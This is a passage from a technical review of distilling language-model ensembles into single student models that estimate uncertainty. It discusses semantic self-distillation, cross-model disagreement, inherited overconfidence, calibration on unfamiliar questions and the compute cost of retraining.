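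Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, predict the spread of a model's answers before it writes any. They drew 32 answers to each of 4,000 questions, converted the answers' meanings into vectors, and trained a small network to predict the distribution of those vectors from the model's internal state after reading the question. Across seven models from five families, the small network detected wrong trivia answers with an average AUROC of 0.708. Measuring the spread of 32 real samples gave 0.699, but grouping the samples by meaning and calculating the entropy across groups gave 0.804. A network trained directly on whether answers were right reached 0.771, also using a single pass through the model. Developers who have correctness labels may therefore get better results by training a network to predict correctness than by training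 it to imitate an ensemble.

Each of those students learned from one model's own samples. The closest work on disagreement between different developers' models concerns images. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) found the 50 reference images that each vision model represented as most similar to a given image. They measured agreement as the share of these neighbours that one model had in common with the others, and trained a small network to predict it from that one model's representation. Across six starting models, the correlation between predicted and measured agreement was 0.70 to 0.77, so the predictions explained roughly half of the variation.

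A similar test on language models would be to calculate Hamidieh and colleagues' cross-model score on training questions, then train a network to predict that score from one model's internal state. No one appears to have published this. Success would depend on whether the model's internal state differs between the facts and the falsehoods it has learned. The network would also miss mistakes that all the models share, because the score can't detect them.

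Models from different developers may also differ in reliability. In *Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation via Teacher-Informed Mixture Priors*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine several teachers in a Bayesian prior for one student and weight each teacher according to the entropy of its predictions. They tested this on proteins and images. For preference-tuned teachers, low entropy may reflect overconfidence instead of knowledge, so it would be safer to set the weights using labelled data.

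### Inherited overconfidence

If every member gives the same wrong answer 95% confidence, the student learns to do the same. In *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021) found that better-calibrated teachers produced better-calibrated students. They used fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a small language model without preference tuning. To improve the teacher, they calibrate the members, average them and then distil the result. They fit a temperature for the teacher's predictions and leave the student's at 1, so that the student's own probabilities are calibrated.

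In the earlier four-member example, a single temperature lowered confidence in unanimous answers to 80%, matching their accuracy. A student trained on the corrected averages would learn the right overall level of confidence, but it couldn't learn which unanimous answers were wrong, because they would all have the same target. Training partly on the correct answers could help with that.

A student can also be more confident than its teacher if the developer stores too little of the teacher's output. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) trained small student models on one sampled answer per question from GPT-2, an old base model. The students' answers varied less than the teacher's. When a teacher returns only text, storing several answers to each question would preserve more of its uncertainty.

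### Questions unlike the training set

The student learns how the ensemble behaves only on the questions in its training set. In a test with artificial data, Malinin and colleagues found regions far from the training points where the ensemble's members disagreed but the Dirichlet student predicted little disagreement. They corrected this by also training the student on the ensemble's predictions for points in a ring around the data.

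The same remedy helped with images. The ensemble's disagreement distinguished CIFAR-100 objects from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.884, compared with 0.838 for the Dirichlet student's. Adding images from another dataset to the student's training raised its AUROC to 0.865 but did not improve its ECE on ordinary test images.

Zhao and colleagues trained on OpenbookQA and tested the student on college science questions. The student's ECE was 0.026 on OpenbookQA, but 0.137 in chemistry and 0.157 in physics. The Bayesian teacher's ECE was also high in these subjects, at 0.167 and 0.128, so much of the student's miscalibration came from the teacher. A developer can run the ensemble on unlabelled questions from more subjects, but this helps only where the ensemble becomes less confident.

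### Retraining and access to weights

When the developer changes the underlying model, the old student's uncertainty estimates no longer apply, so the developer has to run the new ensemble on the training questions and train another student. Suppose ten members answer 10,000 questions, the student trains on each question four times, and each training step takes as much compute as three predictions. Together, this takes as much compute as 220,000 predictions. The student then saves nine predictions per question, so it takes about 24,000 questions to recover that compute. Distillation is a poor choice for an application that changes models sooner.

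The developer needs access to the student's weights but not the teachers'. Nemani and colleagues point out that their method also works with teachers that can only be queried, as long as they return probabilities. A developer could therefore distil an ensemble of commercial models into an open model. The student's confidence would describe the ensemble's predictions, so it might not suit answers from one of the commercial models.

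Methods that read a model's internal state are more restrictive because they need access to its internals. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trains predictors to estimate, before a model answers, the confidence it would have afterwards. It could do this only with open models and had to rely on stated confidence for proprietary ones. For a proprietary model, a developer could train a separate small model to predict the ensemble's confidence from the text of the question and answer, but the small model would lack the internal signals that these methods use.
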